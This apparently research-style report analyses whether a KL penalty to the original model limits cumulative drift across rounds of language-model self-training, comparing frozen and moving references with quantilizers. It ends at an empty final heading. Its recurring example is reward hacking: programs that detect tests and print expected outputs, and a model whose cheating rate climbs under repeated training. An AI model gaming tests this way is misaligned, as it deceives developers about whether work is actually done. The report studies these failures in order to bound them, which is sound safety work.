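# Does a KL penalty to the original model cap total drift in repeated self-training?

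## What is being limited, and what does a quantilizer's budget mean?

Self-training methods train a language model on its own text to improve it. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt, and sampling from those probabilities repeatedly yields different answers, some better than others. If a developer can tell which are better, for instance by running the programs the model writes or by scoring the answers with a second model that imitates human ratings, the developer can train the model on the better ones.

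In each round of self-training, the developer draws several answers to each prompt from the current model and gives every answer a numerical score, the reward. Training then shifts the model's probabilities toward the high-scoring answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the reward enters the training update directly. In filtered fine-tuning, the family that includes STaR and ReST, the developer discards the answers that fail a reward test and trains on the rest as if a person had written them. Let π0 be the original model, before the first round, and πt the model after round t. Round t+1 draws its answers from πt, so whatever round t made more common appears more often in the next batch, where it can score well again.

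Small changes compound in this way, which is a problem because the reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the developer wants. A program can pass its tests because it solves the problem, or because it detects the tests and prints the expected results. If cheating programs score as well as honest ones, or better, repeated training can make them more common. The developer usually has some reason to trust the original model, but less reason to trust a model twenty rounds later. This is a reason to limit the total change from the original model, which requires a way to measure it.

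### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a model π and the original model π0 answering the same prompt,

KL(π‖π0) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the answer y is now than under the original model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and log 2, about 0.69 nats, equals one bit. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret KL as evidence. If π produced an output and an observer is trying to tell which of the two models did, KL is the expected amount of evidence pointing to π. For a model that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the KL of a whole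 answer is the expected sum of the KLs at each token, so long answers have more room to diverge.

Take a prompt with only two kinds of answer, an honest program and a cheating one. The original model cheats 1% of the time and a later model 20% of the time. Then

KL(later‖original) = 0.2·log(0.2/0.01) + 0.8·log(0.8/0.99) ≈ 0.60 − 0.17 = 0.43 nats.

The order of the two models matters. Averaging over the original model's answers instead gives KL(original‖later), which is about 0.18 nats. The gap between the two directions widens as the bad behaviour gets rarer in the original. If the original model had cheated one time in a million, the later model's 20% would put KL(later‖original) at 2.26 nats, while the reverse figure would rise only from 0.18 to 0.22. The original's answers almost never include cheating, so an average over them can't show how common it has become. Cohen and colleagues call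 KL(new‖base) the "safety-conscious" choice because it heavily penalizes making very unlikely behaviour likely. All KL figures from here on use that direction, and total drift after t rounds means KL(πt‖π0).

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Developers rarely impose KL as a hard limit. They subtract it from the reward, and training looks for the policy π (the RL term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, here a model choosing answers) that maximises

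E[r] − β·KL(π‖reference),

where E[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π, the reference is whichever model the developer wants to stay near, and β is the penalty strength. Larger β means a stronger pull. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online textbook on training language models from human feedback, presents this as the canonical reward for language models and traces the idea to dialogue agents in 2017, before large language models existed.

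The objective has an exact optimum in closed form. With the original model as reference, it is the tilted policy

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The proof takes three lines. Taking logarithms in the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Put that expression for r into the objective, for any policy π at all, and the terms in π0 cancel, which leaves

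E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*. If training doesn't reach the optimum, the resulting policy's objective value is β·KL(π‖π*) below the maximum. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states this equality as a lemma and credits the general form to O'Donoghue. The argument doesn't depend on any special property of π0, so the formula also holds with another reference model in its place.

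The exponential makes the result very sensitive to β. Suppose the earlier model, which cheats 1% of the time, faces a problem so hard that cheating programs earn reward 1 and honest ones earn 0. The tilted policy cheats 2.7% of the time with β = 1, 36% with β = 0.25, and 99.6% with β = 0.1. If β is low enough, the reward gained by diverging from the original model outweighs the KL penalty.

### Reference, starting weights and data

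When people say that a round of training "starts from" a model, they can mean three things: the reference model, which is the one in the KL term; the starting weights, which are the parameter values at which training begins; or the generating model, which writes the answers that are scored. These can be different models. In round five, for example, a developer could load the weights of π4, sample answers from π4, and penalise divergence from π0. If the developer uses π0 in the KL term in every round, the reference is frozen. If round five used π4 in the KL term instead, with everything else unchanged, the penalty would measure only the change since round four, and the reference would be moving. Both are ordinary practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes the reference as most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow instructions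 from examples, but notes that it can also be a previous RL checkpoint.

The formula for the tilted policy includes the reference and the reward, but not the starting weights or the generating model. If training always reached the exact optimum, the starting weights and generating model would not affect the result. In practice they do, because training stops early and uses a finite sample. An answer that the generating model never writes never gets a score. In on-policy methods, the model being trained generates its own data as it goes, while off-policy methods use answers from an older or different model. Both can use either kind of KL term.

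Starting each round from the original weights is a weaker safeguard than it may sound, because KL compares outputs, not weights. For a small change u in the weights, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the approximation KL ≈ ½·uᵀFu, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly each direction of change affects the probabilities of answers on the training prompts. The weights can move far in directions that barely affect these probabilities with almost no increase in KL, while a small step in other directions can increase it a lot.

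Some RL algorithms restrain each update even without a KL penalty to π0, which adds to the confusion. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common, discourages the model from moving far from the version that generated the latest batch. This controls how fast the model changes. A developer can drop the explicit KL penalty, rely on PPO's restraint, and get smooth, well-behaved training even though nothing in it refers to π0.

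### The quantilizer and its budget

In a separate, theoretical line of work on limited optimisation, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. She was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, explains her motive. Theorists commonly model an ideal agent as one that takes whatever action has the highest expected utility. If the utility function omits something the operators care about, such an agent has no reason to spare it. The announcement gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor wanted a guarantee that would hold even though the operators don't know what they have left out and so can't simply add the missing terms.

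She proposed giving up on the single best action. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions that the operators have some reason to trust, such as the actions a human would plausibly take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the best fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top tenth, and a 1-quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, the quantilizer turns into a maximiser over all the actions the base distribution could produce.

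To compare this with self-training, let the original model be the base distribution and its answers the actions. The answers above the cutoff have total probability q under π0, so the quantilizer has to scale them up by 1/q to make its own probabilities sum to one:

Q(y) = π0(y)/q above the cutoff, and Q(y) = 0 below it.

A quantilizer makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves this, including for the case where one answer, y, straddles the cutoff. That answer gets the probability left over after the answers above it are assigned theirs. Since its base probability and theirs add up to at least q, the remainder is at most π0(y)/q.

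When no answer straddles the cutoff, every answer the quantilizer can give has a density ratio of 1/q, so the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, is log(1/q). This is the quantilizer's divergence budget. It is 2.30 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.61 nats for q = 0.01, and it grows by 0.69 nats each time q halves. When an answer does straddle the cutoff, the divergence is below the budget, sometimes far below. In the two-answer example, where cheating ranks highest, a 0.1-quantilizer cheats 10% of the time and gives honest programs the other 90%, and its divergence is only 0.14 nats.

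What Taylor was after is the bound on cost. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone knows what it is. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ (π0(y)/q)·c(y) = E_π0[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If the original model gives a disastrous answer once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer based on it gives that answer at most once in ten thousand, even if the answer scores very highly.

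Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. Any policy that meets the bound for every possible cost must meet it for the cost that is 1 on one particular answer and 0 on all others, so that answer's density ratio can be at most 1/q. Since this limit applies to every answer, a policy maximizes expected utility by raising the best answers to the limit and giving the rest zero probability, which is what a quantilizer does.

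A quantilizer's protection comes from the ceiling on its density ratio, although log(1/q) is a fair summary of how far it moves from the original model. If the original model does some harmful thing once in a thousand answers, a 0.1-quantilizer, whose KL divergence is at most 2.30 nats, does it at most 1% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could do it 43% of the time by concentrating all its movement on that one behaviour. This is possible because KL is an average of the log density ratio, so the ratio can be very large on a minority of answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* applies the general-purpose bound from KL to harm ratings between 0 and 1, where the average rating can change by no more than √(KL/2). At 2.30 nats this limit is 1.07, which rules out nothing. The bound is informative only below 2 nats, and even there it limits the added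 harm to a fixed amount, regardless of how rare the harm was to begin with.

The bound on expected harm is relative to the original model, so if that model's ordinary answers are already harmful on average, ten times that harm may be intolerable. Carey splits true performance into the explicit reward and a hidden part that the designer failed to specify, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its explicit reward minus k/q. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, this guarantee fails, because the quantilizer might discard the actions whose hidden benefits offset the harms of the others. In that case, only plain imitation of the base distribution guarantees any minimum performance.

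Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In all three they beat the RL agents, which earned high explicit reward but did badly on the real objective. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better at controlling a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in a car-driving task and a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the conditions of the theorem. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer that the theorem describes. *Quantilization*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and this report uses it as a yardstick.

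The budget also covers only one decision. MIRI concedes in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, an agent that plays two independent games and picks from the top eighth of its options in each can make a particular pair of moves 64 times as likely as the base would, although each move alone is only 8 times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination, the relevant bound is 64.

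### Where the KL penalty comes in

Cohen and colleagues list quantilization as an approach closely related to KL regularisation. Both start with a distribution that people have some reason to trust and improve on it by a limited amount. A participant in an online discussion of AI alignment went further, arguing that RL with a KL penalty to the pretrained model amounts to a more elegant form of quantilization, and that the field had adopted it more or less by accident. On this account, developers added the penalty because outputs became incoherent without it, and the safety benefit was a side effect.

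The tilted policy differs from a quantilizer in two ways. A quantilizer cuts off everything below a threshold, whereas the tilted policy keeps every answer possible and reweights smoothly. A quantilizer also has a ceiling built into its definition, whereas the penalty only discourages movement, so how much it permits depends on β and on how widely the rewards vary. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for answers that the original model finds likely, and maximising r(y) + β·log π0(y), would make the best policy give the same answer every time. Carey shows that methods which settle on one action in this way can do arbitrarily badly when the space of actions is large. The KL term avoids this because it also penalises the policy for concentrating its own probability.

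The same forum participant warned that developers could train in many stages and compute the penalty in each stage only against the model from the stage before. The small divergences from each stage would then add up until the process no longer resembled quantilization. Because the outputs would still read well, developers who adopted the penalty to keep text fluent would have no obvious reason to notice.

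Repeated quantilizing shows how quickly this could go wrong. If the top tenth of the original model's answers becomes the new base distribution, taking the top tenth of that by the same ranking gives a 0.01-quantilizer of the original. After ten such rounds, q is one in ten billion, the divergence from the original is 23 nats, and the cost bound permits ten billion times the original cost, even though each round stayed within its own budget of 2.30 nats.

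A developer also cannot find the total drift by adding up the KL of the separate rounds. Suppose the share of cheating programs rises from 1% to 5% in one round and from 5% to 20% in the next. The two steps measure 0.04 and 0.14 nats, but the total drift is 0.43 nats, more than double their sum. KL lacks the rule that holds for distances on a map, where the legs of a journey always add up to at least the straight-line distance between its ends. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme case in which two policies are each arbitrarily close to a third, yet the divergence between them is infinite.

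With a frozen reference, the penalty in every round would measure divergence from π0. The developer would still load the latest weights and sample from the latest model, so each round would still build on the one before. We can use the mathematics of the tilted policy to determine whether the penalty sets a fixed limit on total drift, one that still holds after a thousand rounds, or only slows its growth.

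## Does a frozen reference cap total drift however many rounds are run?

A frozen reference caps total drift however many rounds are run, provided that each round's model does at least as well on the penalised objective as the original model, π0, would. Each nat of divergence from π0 lowers the objective by β, while the reward on a prompt can rise by at most R, the highest available reward minus the lowest. A model that scores at least as well as the original therefore can't have diverged from it by more than R/β nats.

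### The bound and its condition

The original model's score on the penalised objective is simply its average reward, because its divergence from itself is zero. Suppose the model after round t scores at least as well:

E_πt[r] − β·KL(πt‖π0) ≥ E_π0[r].

Rearranging gives

KL(πt‖π0) ≤ (E_πt[r] − E_π0[r])/β ≤ R/β.

The round number t is only a label in the proof, which uses no facts about the training algorithm, the starting weights, the generating model or the earlier rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 10 nats after any number of rounds. The middle expression is often much tighter than R/β. For example, if the original model already passes 70% of the tests, no later model can gain more than 0.3 in average reward, so the cap falls to 3 nats.

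If a model scores ε below the original, the cap on its drift loosens to (R + ε)/β. A shortfall of 0.05 adds 0.5 nats to the cap at β = 0.1 and 5 nats at β = 0.01.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove the same cap for the exact optimum. They write it as 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute value the reward can take, so their 2R′ corresponds to R here. They also point out that the divergence could be unbounded if the reward model could give some answer an arbitrarily high score, because the optimum would put nearly all its probability on that answer. Developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, which keeps R finite, but R then has to be the range after the rescaling. For example, if 1% of answers pass under a pass-fail reward, dividing the reward by its standard deviation widens its range from 1 to about 10 and raises the cap by the same factor.

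In general, the cap applies only to the average drift across prompts, because training maximises an objective averaged over them. A model can drift further than R/β on one prompt if it gains enough reward with little drift on others. This can't happen at the exact optimum, because each prompt has its own tilted policy and each of those policies obeys the cap.

### A worked example, in round 1 and round 100

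Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and β = 0.217. (The value is 1/log 100, which makes the later comparison with a quantilizer easy.)

| Answer | Probability under π0 | Reward | exp(r/β) | Probability at the optimum | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.32 | 3.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.36 | 36 |

The average reward rises from 0.055 to 0.518, and the divergence is 1.36 nats. This is below both the R/β bound of 4.61 nats and the tighter bound of 2.14 nats, which uses the actual gain in reward.

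In the second round, the developer samples from the new model, and C, which used to turn up once in a hundred answers, makes up more than a third of the batch. But all three answers now have the same reward after the penalty, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)). For A it is 0 + 0.224, where the penalty term adds to the reward because A has become rarer than it was in the original model. For B it is 0.5 − 0.276, and for C it is 1 − 0.776. All three equal 0.224, so shifting probability from one answer to another gains nothing, and the second round and every later one leave the model unchanged.

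The optimum is also unique, so if early rounds stop short of it, later rounds can only move the model closer to it. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) likewise evaluates a learner over T rounds against a single optimal policy, defined by one fixed reference. This argument depends on π0 staying in the KL term. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, instead measures divergence from the recent model that generated the data, so the optimum moves whenever that model changes.

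Real training misses the optimum. In the example, the best possible score is 0.224 and the original model scores 0.055, so a trained model can fall short of the best score by up to 0.169 and still satisfy the condition for the cap. A finite sample is one common cause of a shortfall. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact shortfall in this case. If the model can learn only from a stored set of answers S, the best policy confined to S falls short by β·log(1/π*(S)), where π*(S) is the total probability that the optimal policy assigns to S.

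If the batch contains no C, which is likely when C is a one-in-a-hundred answer and the batch is small, the shortfall is 0.217·log(1/0.64) = 0.096. That is within the margin, and the resulting model, which splits its answers about evenly between A and B, has drifted only 0.56 nats. If the training set keeps only C, the model always answers C. Its shortfall is then 0.223, which puts it 0.054 below the original. Its drift is 4.61 nats, exactly the maximum that the bound with slack allows when the actual gain in reward, 0.945, replaces R.

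### Two sharper facts about the exact optimum

The exact optimum satisfies more than the R/β cap. Its density ratio is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the original model. That average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp(r_max/β)/exp(r_min/β) = exp(R/β).

The same argument in reverse shows that every answer remains at least exp(−R/β) times as likely as it was. In the example, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely, and the largest actual increase is 36 times. A quantilizer's protection also depends on limiting how many times more likely any answer can become.

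The second fact is that the divergence has a lower cap when the penalty is strong. Let s be 1/β, and let A(s) be log Z at that value. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the slope A′(s) is the average reward of the tilted policy and that the policy's divergence from the original is s·A′(s) − A(s). The derivative of this divergence is s·A″(s), where A″(s) is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. So as the penalty weakens and s rises from zero, the divergence grows at a rate of s times the variance.

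A quantity confined to a range R can't have a variance above R²/4, because it never lies more than R/2 from the middle of the range. Adding up the growth from s = 0 to s = 1/β therefore gives

KL(π*‖π0) ≤ (R²/4)·(1/β)²/2 = R²/(8β²).

For the three answers, this cap is 2.65 nats, compared with 4.61 from R/β and a true value of 1.36. With R = 1 and β = 1, the difference is proportionally larger, at 0.125 nats compared with 1. Both caps equal 8 nats when β = R/8, and R/β is tighter when β is smaller than that.

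The divergence can come close to R/β. If R = 1 and β = 0.05, the cap is 20 nats. If the only answer with reward 1 has a probability of about four in a hundred million under the original model, the optimum gives that answer 95% of the time, and its divergence is 16 nats. A frozen reference with a small β guarantees a finite limit on drift, but that limit can allow a nearly complete change of behaviour.

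Neither of these facts has to hold for a model that merely scores higher than the original. In the three-answer example, a policy could answer C 93% of the time and divide the rest between A and B in their original proportions. It would score 0.059, just above the original's 0.055, so the R/β cap applies to it. But its drift would be 4.03 nats, well over the optimum's limit of 2.65. The ceiling on the density ratio no longer applies either, because KL is an average and can stay near 0.01 nats while a very rare answer becomes a million times more likely.

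### When the reward changes between rounds

So far the reward has been the same in every round, but developers often change it between rounds to counter reward hacking, where a model scores well on the stand-in reward and badly on what people wanted from it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual defence, which is to collect fresh human comparisons on the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model before the next round. Each round then has its own reward r_t and its own objective.

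If each round's model beats the original on the new objective, the same proof holds with r_t in place of r. The cap is R/β, where R is now the widest reward range in any round. The result is stronger for exact optima, because round t's policy is proportional to π0·exp(r_t/β) and doesn't depend on earlier rewards. Suppose that after round one, the raters in the example switch to scoring A at 1 and C at 0. The new optimal policy answers A 99% of the time, and total drift falls from 1.36 nats to 0.07.

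Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) analyse a two-stage method built this way in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The first stage samples from π0, estimates the reward and tilts π0 by the estimate. The second stage samples from the resulting policy, re-estimates the reward from both batches and tilts π0 again, rather than the first-stage policy. The second-stage samples come from a policy further from π0, but the final policy is under the same cap as the first. Following Song and colleagues, they quote a radius of 2B/β for rewards between 0 and B. The derivation above gives half that, because the reward range is B.

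The cap may fail if each round improves only on the previous one. Developers may naturally settle for this, since training starts from the latest weights and they want to improve on the latest model. If the reward doesn't change, the cap is still R/β. Round t scores at least as well as round t−1, which scores at least as well as round t−2, and so on back to the original model, so πt scores at least as well as π0.

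With a changing reward the chain breaks, because each link compares two models on a different objective. What survives is a bound on each step:

KL(πt‖π0) ≤ KL(πt−1‖π0) + (E_πt[r_t] − E_πt−1[r_t])/β.

Every round can add up to R/β, and after t rounds the total can reach t·R/β.

That growth can occur and is not just an artefact of loose algebra. Let β = 0.5 and R = 1, so that the frozen-reference cap would be 2 nats. In round t, the reward is 1 for one particular answer and 0 for all others. The rewarded answer has probability exp(−1.5t) under the original model, which is 22%, 5% and 1.1% in the first three rounds. If each round's model always gives that round's rewarded answer, its drift is 1.5t nats. From the second round on, each model scores 0.25 higher than its predecessor on the current objective, because its reward is higher by 1 and its penalty by only 0.75. After ten rounds, the drift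 is 15 nats and the model always gives an answer that the original would give once in 3.3 million tries. On the tenth objective it scores −6.5, while the original scores about 0.

The example is a worst case, and no well-run optimiser would end up there, since reverting to π0 would raise the score by 6.5. But a trainer that starts from the last model's weights and uses only the last model's answers may not get back to π0, even if each round improves on the one before.

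How much the reward changes also matters. Let Δ_t be the range of r_t − r_t−1, the most that the revision can alter the difference between two answers' scores. Each revision can cost the current model at most Δ_t relative to the original, so if every round improves on its predecessor,

KL(πt‖π0) ≤ (R + Δ_2 + … + Δ_t)/β.

Ten revisions to a reward model, each changing score differences by at most 0.02, add at most 0.2 to the numerator. The cap stays finite over any number of rounds if the revisions shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, but not if the reward model changes substantially every round.

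Even with exact optimisation in every round, the cap R_t/β rises if the reward range R_t keeps growing. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies a model whose reward for an answer is the log-probability that the original model, π0, gives it. The optimum raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalises them, which sharpens the model toward its likeliest answers. If a developer instead recomputed this reward from the latest model each round and kept π0 in the KL term, each round would divide the previous power by β and then add 1. At β = 2, the power would settle at 2. At β = 0.5, it would go 3, 7, 15 and so on, until the model gave almost nothing but the original's single likeliest answer. The reference would stay fixed and R_t/β would be a valid cap in every round, but the cap would rise because R_t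 grows with the power.

### A check after each round

A developer can test the condition by sampling the original model's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts before the first round and storing them. After each round, the developer samples the new model's answers to the same prompts and scores both sets with the current reward. Averaging log πt(y) − log π0(y) over the new model's answers estimates its drift. The new model passes if its average reward minus β times its drift is at least the original's average reward. At the optimum of the three-answer example, the new model's penalized reward is 0.224 and the original's average reward is 0.055.

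This procedure already measures drift along the way, but the cap is still useful as a rule fixed in advance. If the developer rejects every model that fails the test and falls back on π0, which always passes, then every accepted model has drifted by at most R/β on the measured prompts, apart from sampling error, however poorly the optimiser performs. If the reward has changed, last round's model is not an automatic fallback, because it passed a test based on the old reward and must be tested again under the new one.

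Computing the cap divides any error in either score by β, so the sample should be large when the penalty is weak. The two log-probabilities should also come from the same software because, as Zhang notes, the engines used for generating text and for training can assign different probabilities even with identical weights.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows why the check should use the new model's own answers. It starts from the tilted-policy formula with a frozen reference, but fits that formula to a fixed set of human comparisons and never samples from the model during training. Song and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can match the reward closely on the original model's answers and still have infinite divergence from the original model, because the loss doesn't measure the probability placed on answers outside the data. When they trained two small language models to summarise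 forum posts, DPO took the models 44.9 and 69.0 nats from the reference. Adding a KL term computed on the models' own samples cut that to 27.1 and 49.0 nats, and the summaries won more often in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

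## What happens to total drift when the reference moves every round?

If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after every round, the R/β cap applies only to the change within each round, and total drift can far exceed it. This is common. For example, iterative DPO generates and ranks new answers between rounds of DPO, and its standard reference is the previous round's model (Fu and Xue, *TPMM-DPO*, 2026).

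### The penalty weakens with every round

Suppose the reward stays fixed and each round reaches its exact optimum. The first round tilts the original model and gives π1 ∝ π0·exp(r/β). The second round tilts π1 by the same factor:

π2 ∝ π1·exp(r/β) ∝ π0·exp(2r/β).

Every further round multiplies in another exp(r/β), so after T rounds

πT ∝ π0·exp(T·r/β).

When the reference moves every round, T rounds produce the same tilted policy that a frozen reference would give with a penalty strength of β/T. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 end in the same place as a single round at β = 0.1. Shu and colleagues prove this equivalence for repeated fine-tuning on reward-weighted samples. Replacing β with β/T in the R/β cap gives T·R/β, which grows with every round.

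In the three-answer example, where β = 0.217, a moving reference gives the following results.

| Round | A | B | C | KL from the previous model | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 8.2% | 91% | 0.71 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.06 | 4.53 |

The first round is the same as with a frozen reference, because the reference is π0 in both cases. A frozen reference would then hold the model at 1.36 nats in every later round. With a moving reference, the second round no longer penalizes the model for having made C 36 times as likely, so the model can gain reward by making C even more likely.

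The same thing happens in control theory. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) studies a controller that adds random noise to its actions to learn about the system it is steering. When each policy serves as the reference for the next, the variance of that noise shrinks toward zero in proportion to one over the number of iterations. The paper's remedy is to flatten each policy somewhat before using it as a reference.

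### How far the drift can go

Total drift does have a ceiling, but the penalty strength doesn't set it. Let p be the total probability that the original model gives to the answers with the highest reward. As the rounds continue, all other answers fade away, and the best ones keep their original proportions to each other. Their density ratio approaches 1/p. No answer's ratio can exceed 1/p in any round, because the best answers always have the highest ratio and their probabilities can't add up to more than one. So

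KL(πT‖π0) ≤ log(1/p) for every T.

For the three answers, p = 0.01, so the ceiling is log(100) = 4.61 nats. This equals the frozen-reference cap R/β only because the example uses β = 1/log(100). If β were ten times larger, at 2.17, the frozen-reference cap would fall to 0.46 nats. Drift under the moving reference would still approach 4.61 nats, but ten times more slowly.

How tightly the ceiling limits drift depends on the reward. With a pass-fail test, p is the original model's pass rate, so a model that already passes 70% of the time can drift by at most 0.36 nats on that prompt, even with a moving reference. If a reward model instead gives every text a slightly different score, the best answer may be a single text. A 500-token text to which the original model gives an average of 87% per token has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the ceiling is 69 nats. A quantilizer allowed that much drift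 could do up to 10³⁰ times the original model's expected harm. Zhang's bound on a deterministic policy's penalty gives an even higher worst case of H·log(1/p_min) for a text of H tokens, where p_min is the smallest probability the reference gives to any token. With 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is at least 5,700 nats.

Training can gradually find a text with probability 10⁻³⁰ under the original model, even though no early batch would contain it. Suppose an answer consists of 30 independent choices, each with a best option that the original model takes 10% of the time and that earns 1/30 of the reward. Nearly every batch contains examples of every best option, although the answer that gets all 30 right has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. With β = 0.1, a frozen reference allows 0.18 nats of drift. With a reference that moves every round, drift reaches 36 nats after ten rounds and 66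 after twenty.

### Small steps that don't add up

A developer who watches only the KL from each round to the next could easily miss this. If every round's model scores at least as well as its predecessor on that round's objective, then

β·KL(πt‖πt−1) ≤ E_πt[r] − E_πt−1[r].

When we sum this inequality over all the rounds, the intermediate rewards cancel, leaving the total gain in reward on the right. That gain is at most R, so the per-round divergences add up to at most R/β, however many rounds there are. This is the same cap as before, but it now limits their sum, which can be much smaller than the total drift.

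Suppose a model cheats once in a million answers and is trained with reward 1 for cheating, 0 for honesty and β = 1. With a frozen reference, it would cheat 2.7 times in a million. With a moving reference, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by e, so the model cheats 2% of the time after ten rounds, 55% after fourteen and 99.8% after twenty. After twenty rounds, its total drift is 13.8 nats, while the per-round divergences add up to about 0.5.

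The discrepancy is easiest to work out when rewards follow a normal distribution under the original model. Let their standard deviation be σ = 1 and let β = 2. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β, here 0.5, and leaves its spread alone. The KL between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so each round measures 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats. After ten rounds the mean has moved by 5, and total drift is 5²/2 = 12.5 nats, ten times the 1.25 that the steps add up to. An average answer now scores as well as the best one in 3.5 million did originally. After a hundred rounds the factor would be a hundred, since drift grows with the square of the number of rounds. (Normal rewards have no maximum, so here there is no ceiling either.)

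Both figures come from the same log ratios, averaged over different answers. For any single answer,

log(πT/π0) = log(π1/π0) + log(π2/π1) + … + log(πT/πT−1).

Round one's KL is the average of log(π1/π0) over answers from π1. Round one's contribution to total drift is the average of the same log ratio over answers from πT, which are mostly answers that round one made more likely. In the normal-distribution example, round one's KL is 0.125 nats, but the round contributes 2.375 nats to the total drift after ten rounds.

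For every answer, log density ratios add across rounds, so limits on them add too. If no answer becomes more than M times as likely in any round, none can become more than M^T times as likely in T rounds, and total drift is at most T·log M. Each quantilizer step with fraction q has M = 1/q, so total drift over T steps is at most T·log(1/q). A developer can therefore keep total drift under 4.61 nats over ten rounds by ensuring that no answer becomes more than 1.58 times as likely in any round. A limit on per-round KL gives no comparable guarantee.

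### When a moving reference ends in the same place as a frozen one

The penalty strength can also change from round to round. If round t uses β_t, the exponents add up to

πT ∝ π0·exp(r·(1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + … + 1/β_T)).

A frozen reference with penalty strength β_f gives π0·exp(r/β_f). Unless all answers have the same reward, the two policies are equal only if

1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + … + 1/β_T = 1/β_f.

If the number of rounds T is known and every round uses the same penalty β, the developer needs β = T·β_f to match the result with a frozen reference. In the three-answer example, where that result is 1.36 nats, this means β = 2.17 in each of ten rounds, or 21.7 in each of a hundred.

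If the number of rounds is open-ended, no constant penalty works, and the penalties have to grow fast enough for the sum of 1/β_t to stay finite. Doubling the penalty each round is enough, since with penalties of 2β_f, 4β_f, 8β_f and so on, the sum approaches 1/β_f without exceeding it. Raising the penalty in equal steps, to β, 2β, 3β and so on, is too slow, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. When the penalties do grow fast enough, later rounds hardly change the model, which removes much of the reason to run them.

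The rule describes exact optima, which real training may not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that resetting the reference during training steers a model toward flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely affect its score and the reward tends to be more accurate. If so, two procedures with the same exact optimum could produce models of different quality.

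Changing rewards bring out another difference. With a frozen reference, each round's optimum depends only on the current reward. With a moving reference, every past reward stays in the exponent, and with a constant β

πT ∝ π0·exp((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T)/β),

which is what a frozen reference would give for the average of all the rewards at a penalty of β/T. If the raters in the three-answer example reverse their scores after round one, the rewards from the two rounds add up to 1 for every answer, and the second round takes the model exactly back to π0.

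This memory is useful if reward errors are independent from round to round, because the errors partly cancel. Over T rounds, their sum typically grows like √T, while the reward shared across rounds grows like T. The error from a persistent flaw, such as a test suite that cheating programs can always pass, also grows like T. Fu and Xue worry about the errors that don't cancel, since a reference trained on wrong preference labels carries those errors into the next round's objective.

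### The case for moving the reference

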